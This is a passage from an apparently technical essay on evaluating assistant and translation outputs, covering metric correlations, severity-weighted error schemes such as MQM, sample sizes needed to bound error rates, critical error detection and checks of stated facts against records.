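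On the collection with one reference per sentence, BLEU's Pearson correlation with the ratings was 0.46, but its Spearman correlation was −0.32. A few very bad sentences can dominate Pearson correlation because it uses the size of the differences between scores, while Spearman correlation uses only their order. The raters gave most sentences the full 5 points. Sharma and colleagues attributed the negative correlation to the single reference. They also concluded that the two collections were not very challenging, since a simple neural network could already produce high-quality replies.

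These collections also rarely tested the scores on wrong values, because the neural networks wrote placeholders instead of the values themselves. Even without placeholders, the sample size would have been a problem. If one reply in 1,000 contains an error, a sample of 100 has a 90 per cent chance of containing none, and a sample without errors cannot be used to distinguish a metric that ignores errors from one that catches them all.

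*Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017), a larger study, found weaker agreement in similar material. It compared 21 metrics on 2,460 sentences about hotels and restaurants. The crowd workers who rated the sentences saw the facts that each one was supposed to convey. The metrics seemed to follow the ratings for whole systems, but for single sentences the highest correlation was 0.33, for a simple word count, compared with 0.09 for a random number.

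The overlap and similarity scores did somewhat better on the worst sentences. Where the crowd workers thought much of the information was missing, the scores' correlations with human ratings were between 0.3 and 0.5, compared with 0.2 at most elsewhere. They may therefore help a developer find badly broken replies. But no more than 7 per cent of the sentences received low ratings, and Novikova and colleagues warn that average scores don't identify the worst cases.

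### Scores compared with task outcomes

Cancer researchers face a similar problem when they judge a treatment by an early sign, such as the disappearance of a tumour, instead of by survival. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* quotes a warning by Fleming and DeMets that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". An early sign often predicts which patients will do well, but a treatment that improves the sign may still fail to prolong lives. Similarly, replies with high scores may be better on average, but a developer may raise an assistant's score by improving only its greetings. To find out whether this has happened, the developer has to compare the score with what happens in the task.

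Moghe, Sherborne and colleagues (2022) made such a comparison for translation in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics*. They studied programs that understand only English and receive messages in other languages through a translation system. In one example, a user asks in Chinese whether Cambridge has any Jamaican food. The translation reads "Does Cambridge have a good meal in Jamaica?", and the program searches for restaurants in Jamaica.

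The study covered three tasks. In dialogue state tracking, the program works out which slots the user has filled, such as the area of a restaurant or the time of a booking. For this task, the researchers used MultiWOZ conversations that professionals had translated into German, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. In semantic parsing, the program turns a question about flights into a database query. In question answering, it searches a paragraph for the answer to a question.

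To isolate the effect of translation, the researchers first gave each program the original English examples and kept only those it handled correctly. They then gave it the same examples machine-translated into English from the other languages, and counted a breakdown if it failed, which in dialogue state tracking meant getting even one slot wrong.

They tested whether a low score on each of nine metrics predicted a breakdown. For each metric, they used separate data to choose a threshold below which a translation was classified as bad. They then calculated the Matthews correlation between these classifications and the actual breakdowns. The correlation is 1 if every classification is right, about 0 if the classifications are no better than chance, and −1 if every classification is wrong.

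| Metric | Dialogue state tracking | Semantic parsing | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.082 | 0.179 | 0.121 |
| chrF | 0.067 | 0.234 | 0.127 |
| BERTScore | 0.071 | 0.205 | 0.127 |
| COMET-DA | 0.244 | 0.228 | 0.137 |
| COMET-MQM | 0.204 | 0.132 | 0.027 |
| UniTE | 0.262 | 0.225 | 0.012 |
| COMET-QE-DA | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.100 |
| COMET-QE-MQM | 0.094 | 0.211 | 0.033 |
| UniTE-QE | 0.192 | 0.155 | 0.032 |

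UniTE is another trained metric, and the versions with QE in their names use no reference. Moghe and colleagues class any value below 0.3 as negligible, so every value in the table is negligible by their standard. Trained metrics that use a reference were clearly better than BLEU at dialogue state tracking, the task closest to an assistant's work, but not good enough to rely on. A majority vote of the three best metrics reached 0.248 on that task, less than UniTE alone, which suggests that the metrics tend to make the same mistakes.

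COMET-DA gave one translated flight request a score of 0.51, far above the threshold of −0.028, even though the translation had lost the words "United Airlines". It scored a correct translation about a flight from Miami to Cleveland at −0.1, below the threshold. In dialogue state tracking, it missed wrong reservation times and often missed the change from "Leicester" to "Lester". Most of its false alarms on this task were translations with no error, and most of the rest had only left something out, often a polite phrase.

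In live use, no reference exists for a new message. One workaround is to translate the message back into its original language and compare the result with what the user wrote. With this method, COMET-DA's correlation on dialogue state tracking fell from 0.244 to 0.083.

The programs can make mistakes of their own, even on examples they handled correctly in English. One program failed to understand a translation that said "direct" flights where the original said "nonstop", although the wording was good English. In a sample of COMET-DA's apparent mistakes, the researchers blamed the program for 25 per cent in semantic parsing, 20 per cent in question answering and 5 per cent in dialogue state tracking.

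A rough estimate of the effect assumes that breakdowns and successes are equally common and that the metric misclassifies both equally often. The Matthews correlation is then 1 minus twice the share of cases misclassified, so COMET-DA's 0.228 in semantic parsing corresponds to 39 per cent misclassified. Counting a quarter of these as right would raise the correlation to 0.42, so the objection is serious for semantic parsing. In dialogue state tracking, the same correction raises the correlation only from 0.244 to 0.28.

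Another limitation here is that the study tested translations of users' messages, not an assistant's replies, and used only metrics available in 2022. Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026), in *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, used newer translation models and found a similar gap between scores and outcomes. They translated 360 short English texts about one person into Arabic, Russian and Romanian. Native speakers then counted the people mentioned in each translation, since a wrong pronoun can make one person look like two. The researchers cite news reports of asylum applications that failed because a program had translated "I" as "we".

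EuroLLM 22B's translations had the highest average score in all three languages on COMETQE, a metric that needs no reference translation. But native speakers correctly counted one person in 77 to 81 per cent of them, compared with 87 to 89 per cent of the translations by Gemma 3 12B, which had slightly lower scores.

Mohammed and colleagues also had language models play a version of the strategy game Diplomacy in which players in two language groups negotiated through a translation system. Over 75 games, translations of "disarmament" as "armament" correlated at 0.32 with failed orders and 0.34 with conflicts, but at only 0.08 with COMETQE scores. The researchers stress that these correlations don't prove causation.

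Wrong digits gave the opposite result. Games with more mismatched four-digit numbers, such as years, had much lower COMETQE scores (a correlation of −0.89) but hardly more failed orders (0.06). This does not establish that COMETQE detects wrong numbers, because the comparison is between whole games and one of the five translation models was far weaker than the others. That model may have produced most of the mismatches along with many other faults that lowered the score.

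Ratings and outcomes can also agree. *AutoMetrics* (2025) uses about 80 rated examples to build metrics that correlate with human ratings. On Tau-Bench, which tests assistants on customer-service tasks, optimising for these metrics improved results at least as much as optimising for a verifiable measure of success. A metric based on ratings can therefore be useful for a particular task, but showing this required the verifiable measure. *AutoMetrics* also recommends that experts remove metrics that correlate with the ratings by chance.

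### Challenge sets and errors in use

A challenge set removes the effect of rarity because every pair contains an error. Metric M in the calculation above would score the replies with 180 and 810 dollars the same, so it would fail every such pair despite its correlation of 0.99 with human scores. Similarly, WMT (2025) uses specialised tests of translation systems because serious flaws can get "hidden in the average". A challenge set can also show which kinds of error a metric misses, as ACES does for dates, units and names.

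A challenge set can't show how often an assistant makes consequential factual errors, because its designers chose how many to include. The same metric can be useful for one assistant and nearly useless for another, depending on how often each makes such errors. Suppose a metric flags 88 per cent of replies with a wrong amount and 5 per cent of correct replies. If one reply in ten has a wrong amount, about two thirds of the flagged replies are wrong. If one in 1,000 does, only about one flagged reply in 58 is wrong, and staff will soon stop reading the warnings. A challenge set also leaves out errors that its designers didn't think of, such as a new kind of invented promise.

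To estimate how often errors occur, a team has to draw a random sample of real replies and compare each with the record. Even a sample without errors doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability that n independent replies are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the sample size needed to put the rate below p with 95 per cent confidence, set this probability to 0.05:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

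To show with about 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 0.1 per cent, a team needs to check about 3,000 replies and find no errors. If the true rate were 0.1 per cent or higher, a sample of that size would be free of errors at most about 5 per cent of the time. If the team decides in advance to tolerate one error, it needs about 4,750 replies. A rate just under 0.1 per cent still means almost 100 errors in 100,000 replies, which may be too many if each could cost hundreds of dollars.

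Medical researchers use the same calculation for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly investigators looked for such effects, as well as how many patients the trial included. If the people checking an assistant's replies find only 30 per cent of the errors, the team needs 10,000 apparently correct replies instead of 3,000.

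The limit applies only to the mix of requests in the sample. If refunds make up a tenth of an error-free sample of 3,000, the team has checked 300 refund replies, and up to 1 per cent of refund replies could be wrong. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies the rule to subgroups of patients in the same way. To lower the limit for refunds to 0.1 per cent, the team needs 3,000 error-free refund replies, and it needs a new sample if it replaces the model that writes them.

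## Weighting errors by severity

In an error rate, a refund misstated by one dollar counts the same as one misstated by 630 dollars. To make the larger error count for more, evaluators have to grade each error by severity and assign penalty points to each grade. Most work on such schemes comes from translation, and the usual point values suit translations better than refunds.

### Multidimensional Quality Metrics

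Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for marking and grading errors, grew out of two EU translation projects between 2012 and 2018. An annotator compares a translation with its source, highlights each error, and assigns it a category, such as accuracy or punctuation, and a severity. Each severity has a weight, and the penalty for the text is the sum of its errors' weights.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted MQM for research on machine translation. Professional translators annotated the output of leading systems from the 2020 WMT competition and several human translations. Three of them read each segment, usually a sentence, and marked at most five errors in it. The weights were as follows.

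| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Non-translation (too garbled to separate the errors) | 25 |
| Major | 5 |
| Minor | 1 |
| Minor punctuation | 0.1 |
| Neutral (a matter of preference) | 0 |

A major error may confuse or mislead the reader because it changes the meaning significantly or appears in an important place. Readers would notice a minor error, but it wouldn't mislead them. One version of COMET was trained on scores based on these severity levels.

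Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* that accuracy in MQM means agreement with the source text, not factual correctness. For an assistant, the record can replace the source text. The refund reply with 810 dollars then gets 5 penalty points for one major accuracy error, the version with "shall" gets 1 at most, and the correct paraphrase gets 0. Neither BLEU nor BERTScore clearly ranks the three in this order.

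MQM also treated paraphrases more fairly. One of the English-to-German translations was a human paraphrase, worded as differently as possible from an existing reference. WMT's raters had placed it last of ten, but under MQM it came third, behind two other human translations. Freitag and colleagues think it helped that annotators had to mark a specific error before taking off points.

Punctuation errors made up about a fifth of all the errors that annotators marked in the German translations, but because they carried a low weight, they accounted for less than 2 per cent of the machine systems' penalty points.

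### Why the critical level disappeared

Many versions of MQM also have a critical level, above major, for errors that do disproportionate harm in a particular application. Freitag and colleagues left it out because its definition often depends on the context. They were evaluating news translations with no particular application in mind, so they expected annotators to disagree about which errors were critical.

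That reasoning doesn't apply to a refund assistant, because its operator knows what customers use the replies for and often what a mistake costs. A team that copies the weights of 1 and 5 also leaves out the severity level it most needs, so a reply that misstates a $180 refund as $181 may get the same 5 points as one that misstates it as $810.

The weight of 25 does not apply here, because annotators can use it only for text that is badly garbled or unrelated to the source. Gibberish therefore receives five times the penalty of a clear sentence with the wrong amount, "810 dollars". But a customer who receives gibberish will probably ask again, while one who reads "810 dollars" may spend the money.

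### Two assistants

Suppose assistant A misstates the price in 1 per cent of its replies, and each such error costs 400 dollars. Assistant B always gets the price right, but 30 per cent of its replies have a minor fault that costs 10 cents, perhaps because the customer needs a moment longer to understand them. With weights of 5 and 1, the mean penalties are

A: 0.01 × 5 = 0.05

B: 0.30 × 1 = 0.30

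Errors cost 0.01 × $400 = $4 per reply for A and 0.30 × $0.10 = $0.03 for B. A is therefore about 133 times as expensive, even though it looks six times better.

Adding a critical level to the scale doesn't necessarily correct the ranking. The MQM guidance in *Preliminary Stage* sets default weights of 1, 5 and 25 for minor, major and the most severe errors, and *LQM* (2026), an adaptation of MQM, keeps them. *Unify word-level and span-level tasks* (2023) gives a critical error a weight of 10. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) uses an even narrower range, adding up grades from 1 for a slight change of wording to 4 for a substantial distortion. In *Evaluation of translation assignments*, the European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation (2024) multiplies minor errors by 50 and critical ones by 1,500. An older MQM recommendation, which Freitag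 and colleagues list in an appendix, gives 1 point for a minor error and 100 for a critical one.

The table applies each scheme to the two assistants. It puts A's wrong prices in the scheme's most severe category and counts a minor error as 1.

| Scheme | Weight of a wrong price | A's mean penalty | B's mean penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FACET* | 4 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Freitag and colleagues | 5 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
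| *Unify word-level and span-level tasks* | 10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| *Preliminary Stage* and *LQM* | 25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Directorate-General for Translation | 30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Older MQM recommendation | 100 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Actual costs | 4,000 | 40.00 | 0.30 |

The ranking turns only when the weight passes 30. In general, if A makes severe errors at a rate p and B makes minor ones at a rate q, A gets the higher penalty when the weight w of a severe error exceeds q/p. Here q/p is 0.30/0.01, or 30. A is the more expensive assistant whenever q/p is below 4,000, the ratio of the two costs. The weights therefore rank the pair wrongly whenever

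w < q/p < 4,000

A weight of 100 ranks this pair correctly but would misrank it if A improved a little. If A misstated one price in 1,000, its penalty would be 0.10 against B's 0.30, yet its errors would still cost 40 cents per reply against B's 3 cents.

Some schemes also divide the penalty by the length of the text. *LQM* calculates

score = max(0, 100 × (1 − total weight / number of words))

A major error lowers the ten-word refund reply's score to 50. If the assistant adds 90 words of courtesies around the same false sentence, the score is 95. Dividing penalties by word count makes sense for translation, where the source largely fixes the length, but an assistant controls the length of its replies. An operator should instead count penalties per reply or per completed request.

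Capping the total penalty can hide additional serious errors. *MQM-APE* (2024), which uses a language model as the annotator, sets a minimum score of −25, the penalty for one critical error. This protects a translation from an annotator that finds too many errors. But under the same cap, a reply with three critical errors, such as a wrong price, a wrong date and an invented promise, would score no worse than a reply with only one of them.

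### Weights, vetoes, costs and limits

A team can combine errors of different severity in several ways, each of which handles some cases badly. It can add up the errors' weights, reject any assistant that makes a critical error (a veto), estimate the average harm from each assistant's errors, or limit how often severe errors may occur.

Suppose in 10,000 replies, assistant C overcharges 1,000 customers by 50 cents each, while assistant D overcharges one customer by 400 dollars. C's overcharges total 500 dollars, 100 more than D's. The table classifies each of C's overcharges as minor and D's as severe.

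| Method | Assistant C | Assistant D | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 1 and 5 | 1,000 points | 5 points | D, by far |
| Veto for any severe error | Passes | Fails | C |
| Expected cost per reply | 5 cents | 4 cents | D, slightly |
| At most one severe error in 1,000 replies | Passes | Passes | Neither |

Expected cost comes closest to the facts, since the two totals are similar. But it treats 400 dollars from one person as equal to 50 cents from each of 800 people, and the single loss may mean a missed rent payment. A team can account for this by making the cost rise faster than the amount lost. However, the customer who lost 400 dollars will probably notice and get the money back, while few people will complain about 50 cents, so C's customers may end up losing more. The calculation should use what people lose after corrections, plus the staff time that the corrections take.

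A veto works well for a single reply. A reply that invents a refund should fail, however polite it is. But when a veto is applied to a whole assistant, the result depends too much on how many replies are tested. An assistant that makes one severe error in 10,000 replies has a 90 per cent chance of passing a test of 1,000 replies, but only a 5 per cent chance of passing one of 30,000. A developer who tests more thoroughly is therefore more likely to be turned down. A veto also doesn't distinguish an assistant that failed once from one that failed 500 times.

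A limit on the rate of severe errors avoids both problems, but it doesn't account for how bad the permitted errors are. If one reply in 2,000 is severely wrong, the assistant meets a limit of one in 1,000 whether each error costs $400 or $40,000. The operator can add a stricter limit for the largest losses, such as one in 100,000, but testing that limit takes about 300,000 replies without such an error, by the calculation in the previous section.

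An assistant can also meet any limit by refusing to answer. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, deals with part of this problem by counting violations only among the answers that users see:

P(violation | answer accepted) ≤ ε

ε is the highest rate of severe errors the operator will tolerate. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 refund requests, answers 2,000, passes the rest to staff and makes four severe errors. Its error rate is 0.04 per cent of requests but 0.2 per cent of answers. The limit applies to answers, so the requests passed to staff don't dilute the rate, and the assistant fails a limit of 0.1 per cent. It could still pass by answering only the ten easiest requests, which is why Mohandas treats usefulness as a separate quantity to maximise within the limit.

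The method applies the limit to each request. A language model that picks its words partly at random may give 180 dollars in nine attempts and 810 in the tenth. The system therefore generates many replies to the same request, checks each for violations, and answers only when it has enough evidence that the violation rate is below ε. A threshold on the model's confidence offers no such guarantee. If a model is wrong in 10 per cent of its replies and equally confident in all of them, a threshold that accepts any reply also accepts the wrong ones.

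Certifying that an error is rare takes a very large number of replies. With the statistical bound that Mohandas uses and 95 per cent confidence, certifying a rate below 10 per cent takes about 300 replies without a violation, and certifying one below 0.1 per cent takes about 3.4 million, all to a single customer's question. The system also needs a way to recognise a violation, and if it can compare each amount with the record, it can block the false reply instead. A limit on severe errors is more practical as a release condition that a team checks by testing the assistant on a sample of real requests.

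The formula counts every violation equally, whether the reply is wrong by a cent or by 630 dollars. Mohandas also defines a weighted cost of violations, but the guarantee covers only whether a violation occurs. To limit severe errors, the operator has to define a violation as an error whose cost exceeds a chosen threshold.

It makes sense for most operators to reject assistants that exceed the limit on severe errors, then choose among the rest by expected cost, including the cost of requests passed to staff. With a limit of one in 1,000, they would reject assistant A, which gives wrong prices at ten times that rate, and choose between C and D by their actual costs.

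### Detecting critical errors

Applying a limit or a veto requires identifying the severe errors first. Translation researchers call this task critical error detection. A program reads a source sentence and its translation and decides only whether the translation contains an error that makes it unsafe to use.

WMT introduced the task for English to German in 2021, using comments by Wikipedia editors as the source text. Three annotators judged each translation, and the majority judgment was used. The guidelines covered toxic language, reversed negation, numbers, names and safety information, but the published data don't consistently show which kind of error a translation has.

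Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *COMETKIWI*, entered a general quality model in the critical-error part of the 2022 competition. The model had learned from people's overall scores, with no special training in critical errors. It easily beat the organisers' baseline, although nobody else entered that part. Overall scores evidently contain some information about critical errors, even if it carries too little weight in them.

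In *SynCED-EnDe 2025*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2025) built a newer collection from Stack Exchange and GOV.UK texts published between August 2024 and August 2025. They translated the sentences into German with DeepL and had GPT-4o insert one error into half of the translations. People checked the 1,000 pairs in the test set, where 100 of the 500 errors are changed numbers, units, dates or times. Another 8,000 pairs, used for training, were checked only by language models.

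The same team then compared detectors on all three collections. The table gives each detector's Matthews correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026, *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*).

| Detector | WMT 2021 | WMT 2022 | SynCED-EnDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, trained for the task | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o, with instructions only | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
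| LLaMA-3.3-70B, with instructions only | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained for the task | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

GPT-4o appears to perform almost perfectly on errors it inserted itself but poorly on the 2021 data. LLaMA-3.3-70B shows the same gap, so the gap can't be mainly due to GPT-4o being tested on its own errors.

Chopra and colleagues (2025) attributed the higher scores on their collection to its cleaner labels and equal numbers of good and bad translations. The balance of the test set explains very little of the difference. A detector that misjudges 2 per cent of the good translations and 2 per cent of the bad ones has a correlation of 0.96 on a balanced set and 0.95 if 28 per cent of the translations are bad, as in the WMT data of 2021. Balanced training data can't explain the gap for GPT-4o either, since it wasn't trained for the task. The remaining explanations are cleaner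 labels and errors that are easier to detect. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that inserted errors may not resemble the ones that translation systems make. All the detectors in the table are old, and current models may do better on natural errors.

A detector's correlation can drop sharply when errors are rare. If only one translation in 1,000 is bad, the correlation of a detector that misjudges 2 per cent of translations falls to 0.21. An operator who wants to use such a detector to find wrong refund amounts should test it on mistakes the assistant has actually made, at the rate it makes them.

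### Models with the same error rate

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) tested whether real systems with similar error rates differ much in severity, which the invented two-assistant example can't show. The study covered 21 open-weight language models, whose developers have published the trained parameters. Each model answered 10,000 factual questions in eight subjects, including law and finance. Two other models graded each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (largely made up) in steps of 0.5, and a third grade settled large disagreements. A grade of 2 is a moderate error, such as the wrong year for a major event.

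The statistical model comes from seismology, where small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. If N is the number of errors of severity m or higher, then

log₁₀ N = a − b × m

A slope b of 1 means errors become ten times rarer with each extra point of severity. With a slope of 0.5, they become only about three times rarer, so a larger share of the errors are severe. Of the 210 pairs of models, 85 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different slopes (their 95 per cent confidence intervals did not overlap). This count uses grades based on human ratings, and it fell to 31 when only model judges were used.

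Wang's main example is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B. The figures below, from model judges' grades on about 4,000 questions, show why a slope can mislead.

| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with any error | 58.7% | 58.6% |
| Slope b | 0.655 | 1.122 |
| Errors of severity 2.5 or more, per million answers | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| Errors of severity 3 or more, per million answers | 4,261 | 4,260 |
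| Errors of severity 3.5 or more, per million answers | 501 | 752 |

DeepSeek made no more severe errors than Ministral, and fewer of severity 2.5 or more, although its slope implies that it is the more dangerous model. The two slopes probably describe different parts of the severity scale, because in the results for all 10,000 questions the program fitted DeepSeek's slope to every error and Ministral's only to errors of 2.5 or higher.

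Direct counts of severe errors support the general claim better. Qwen3-Next-80B and Mistral-Medium-3 both made errors in about 59 per cent of their answers, but Mistral made more than twice as many errors of severity 3 or higher (7,574 per million against 3,252). Wang compared these counts for all pairs of models with similar error rates, and 58 pairs differed by more than chance would explain. An operator does not need the slope and can report how many errors exceed each cost that matters to the business.

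The grades are unreliable. Agreement between single model judges was 0.374, where 1 would be perfect, and averaging two judges' grades raised it to 0.545. Among three human experts who graded 519 answers, agreement was 0.66 for a single rater and 0.85 for the average of all three. In a check of 340 answers that a model judge had graded 2, a third deserved 0 or 0.5. The judges had often mistaken cautious wording, rounding or a synonym for an error.

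A pilot with 100 answers suggests that model judges could still help staff choose which replies to read first. The judges flagged every answer in which a human expert found a severe error, but the expert confirmed only about one in five of the flags. The pilot also contained too few severe errors to show that the judges rarely miss one.

Other results in the study depend heavily on how the errors are counted. Larger models seemed to have a higher proportion of very severe errors, with a correlation of −0.56 between a model's size and its slope. When Wang fitted every slope to errors of severity 1.5 or more, the correlation became +0.84. The number of distinguishable pairs fell from 38 with a cutoff at severity 2 to 2 with a cutoff at severity 3. Wang reports that 39 per cent of the most severe errors were fabrications, compared with none of the mildest, but this is partly because the scale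 reserves its top grades for fabrication.

In this study, common, minor errors did not reliably predict rare, severe ones. Wang fitted slopes to the models' errors on easy questions and used them to predict how many severe errors the models would make on hard ones. Accurate predictions would save an operator thousands of checks, but these were too low for 17 of the 21 models, and only four came within a factor of 1.5 of the true number.

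### Are the weights arbitrary?

Someone has to choose the weights, and different choices can reverse a ranking. Lommel and colleagues, who include several members of the council that maintains MQM, expect each user of the framework to set penalties that suit the purpose of the text.

Researchers have tried to choose weights less subjectively by testing whether a ranking stays the same when they repeat the evaluation on different samples. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and settled on 5, which gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart. The choice made little difference in their data, since counting only major errors gave almost the same ranking as the full score. From English to German, the systems that made more major errors mostly made more minor ones too. From Chinese to English, the penalties for minor errors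 were nearly the same for every system, so the major errors decided the ranking. Neither pattern holds for assistants A and B.

A stable ranking can also be wrong. In a sample of 100 replies, A makes one pricing error on average and has a 37 per cent chance of making none. With a weight of 5, A looks better than B in nearly every sample. With a weight of 4,000, which matches the costs, A looks much worse in most samples but perfect in the 37 per cent where it makes no pricing errors. Anyone choosing a weight for stability would choose 5, and would consistently rank the more expensive assistant first. Checking more replies would make the ranking with a weight of 4,000 more stable.

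In *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation*, Qian, Orăsan and colleagues (2024) compared four sets of weights on translations of Chinese social media posts. Weights of 1, 5 and 10 had a stability of 0.27, and the other three sets had about 0.05. This is weak evidence for any of the sets. The researchers resampled single translations, all by Google Translate, so the test doesn't show whether the weights would change a ranking of systems.

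An operator can often choose between assistants without exact weights. In the two-assistant example, the operator only needs to know whether a wrong price costs more than 30 times as much as a minor fault, and anyone who has handled a disputed refund would say it does. A report can give the break-even weight along with the ranking. If that weight is close to the likely ratio of costs, the operator needs more data on those costs before choosing.

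Annotators also disagree when they grade individual errors. Lommel and colleagues say that even well-qualified linguists disagree about severity in single sentences because language is ambiguous. In the data of Freitag and colleagues, the strictest of six annotators for Chinese to English gave an average penalty of 6.27 and the most lenient 3.50, although each had a similar share of every system's output. This matters less for amounts of money, because a program can calculate the difference between 180 dollars in the record and 810 in the reply without interpreting anything. For invented promises and vague statements about policy, someone still needs to judge what a customer would reasonably take them to mean.

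Language models don't reliably grade the severity of errors as people do. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 25 university students rated Chinese descriptions of pictures from 0 to 100. Each description had one error, in a person's gender, age, clothing colour or clothing type. The students considered gender errors the most severe, followed by clothing colour, age and clothing type. When they compared descriptions with a correct text, they rated those with colour errors about 12 points lower than those with age errors. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models rated the two almost the same.

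Of the four models in the study, only ByteDance's Doubao ranked the errors in the same order as the students, and it barely distinguished some of them. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest correlation with the students' ratings of the text-only descriptions, 0.78, despite ranking the errors differently from them. Human rankings also differ between studies, since participants in a similar 2020 study ranked colour errors first and age errors last.

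The students were rating the quality of descriptions, and describing a red shirt as blue cost nobody money. A model's grading of such errors is weak evidence of whether it would treat a wrong refund as serious. A judge that grades refund replies needs the operator's own severity definitions, with dollar amounts. For example, an error could be minor below one dollar, major up to 50 dollars, and critical above that or if the reply makes any promise the policy doesn't allow.

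## Checking stated facts and completed tasks

An evaluator who has the record can look for errors in what the assistant said and in what it did. Many assistants now also call tools, which are programs that look up an order, issue a payment or change a booking. In the running example, the assistant might have to enter the refund in the payment system as well as tell the customer about it.

| What the assistant says | What it enters | Amount and date stated | Database |
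|---|---|---|---|
| 180 dollars by 14 March | A refund of 180 dollars | Right | Right |
| 810 dollars by 14 March | A refund of 180 dollars | Wrong | Right |
| 180 dollars by 14 March | Nothing | Right | Wrong |
| 180 dollars by 14 March, and the next order is free | A refund of 180 dollars | Right | Right |

An assistant that says 810 dollars but pays 180 has completed the task, but the customer expects 630 dollars more than they will get. One that says 180 and enters nothing in the database has quoted the record correctly, but the customer gets no money. An evaluator therefore needs to check both the stated facts and the completed task. Even together, these checks miss the invented free order, because the amount, the date and the database entry are all correct.

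### Slot error rate and entity F1

To check statements automatically, a program has to find the values in a reply and assign them to slots. The record in the running example fills two slots, an amount of 180 dollars and a date of 14 March. The slot error rate compares them with the reply:

slot error rate = (missing values + added values) / slots in the record

The reply with the wrong price lacks the correct amount and adds a false one, so its slot error rate is (1 + 1)/2, or 1. Wen, Gašić and colleagues counted errors this way when they tested their sentence generator in 2015. Other researchers count a replaced value as a single error, which gives 0.5, so a report should state which rule it follows. The version with "shall" and the correct paraphrase each score 0 because they contain both values and no others.

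Entity F1 combines precision and recall by the same formula as BERTScore's F1. Precision is the share of the reply's values that are correct, and recall is the share of the expected values that the reply contains. The reply with the wrong price has one correct value out of two and contains one of the two expected values, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. The other two versions score 1. Neither measure changes with phrasing as long as the program recognises the values, so 10,000 correct replies worded in 10,000 different ways would all get a perfect score. Someone can read any reply that scores worse. Some of those replies will be false alarms, because the program may not recognise "a hundred and eighty dollars" as an amount.

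Researchers often take the expected values for entity F1 from a reference reply. If the assistant correctly adds an order number that the reference leaves out, only two of its three values match, and F1 falls to 0.8. Comparing the reply with the full record avoids this problem. Entity F1 also doesn't measure whether each value is in the right slot, so a reply that swapped the Toronto customer's debt and the dealership's offer would still score 1. A slot error rate would reveal the swap if the program could identify which figure was the offer.

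Both measures count a wrong amount of 181 dollars the same as one of 810 dollars, so an operator still has to weigh errors by severity. Both also miss errors that involve no wrong value, such as an added "not" or false advice about bereavement fares, as does an overlap score that gives numbers extra weight.

### Finding errors in sports reports

Longer texts contain many statements that don't fit into slots. Reiter and Thomson (2020), in *Shared Task on Evaluating Accuracy*, invited researchers to submit methods for finding factual errors in computer-written reports of basketball games. Methods could compare a report with the box score (a table of player and team statistics) and other data about the game. Three neural networks wrote the reports and made about 20 mistakes in each.

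Three crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test marked the mistakes in 90 reports. They classified each mistake as a wrong number, a wrong name, another wrong word, a context error, a statement they could not check, or something else. A context error is a true statement that misleads because of the text around it. In the organisers' example, a report gives the points that Marc Gasol scored for the Memphis Grizzlies and then says that Isaiah Thomas "added 15 points". Thomas did score 15 points, but he was playing for the other team. Each worker took 20 to 30 minutes to mark a report of about 300 words, and the process cost about 30 dollars per report.

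A false sentence can often be corrected in several ways. Suppose a report credits Lou Williams with 30 points, six rebounds and seven assists that belong to Solomon Hill. The sentence could be fixed by changing the name or by changing all three numbers. The workers were told to mark as few mistakes as possible, so they would mark only the name. By the same rule, a reply that gives the details of another customer's refund contains one error, however many amounts and dates it includes.

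The teams trained their methods on 60 of the reports and tested them on the other 30, which contained 622 mistakes. The organisers matched each mark made by a method with an overlapping mark made by the crowd workers. Thomson and Reiter (2021) published the results in *Generation Challenges*. The table gives the share of the mistakes that each method found and the share of its marks that were correct.

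| Method | Wrong numbers found | Number marks that were right | Wrong names found | Name marks that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laval University, one person helped by a program | 86% | 88% | 92% | 94% |
| Charles and Pompeu Fabra Universities | 78% | 75% | 75% | 85% |
| National Institute of Japanese Literature | 70% | 42% | 36% | 97% |
| Laval University, program alone | 44% | 35% | 59% | 79% |
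| Eurecom | 21% | 33% | 0% | none made |

The best fully automatic method turned the game data into simple sentences, selected those closest to each sentence in the report, and used a language model to compare them. It missed 22 per cent of the wrong numbers and 25 per cent of the wrong names. The person at Laval missed 14 and 8 per cent, but this doesn't show how well people do unaided, because a program had already highlighted likely mistakes. The organisers also scored that person against the errors marked by three other people, who sometimes disagreed.

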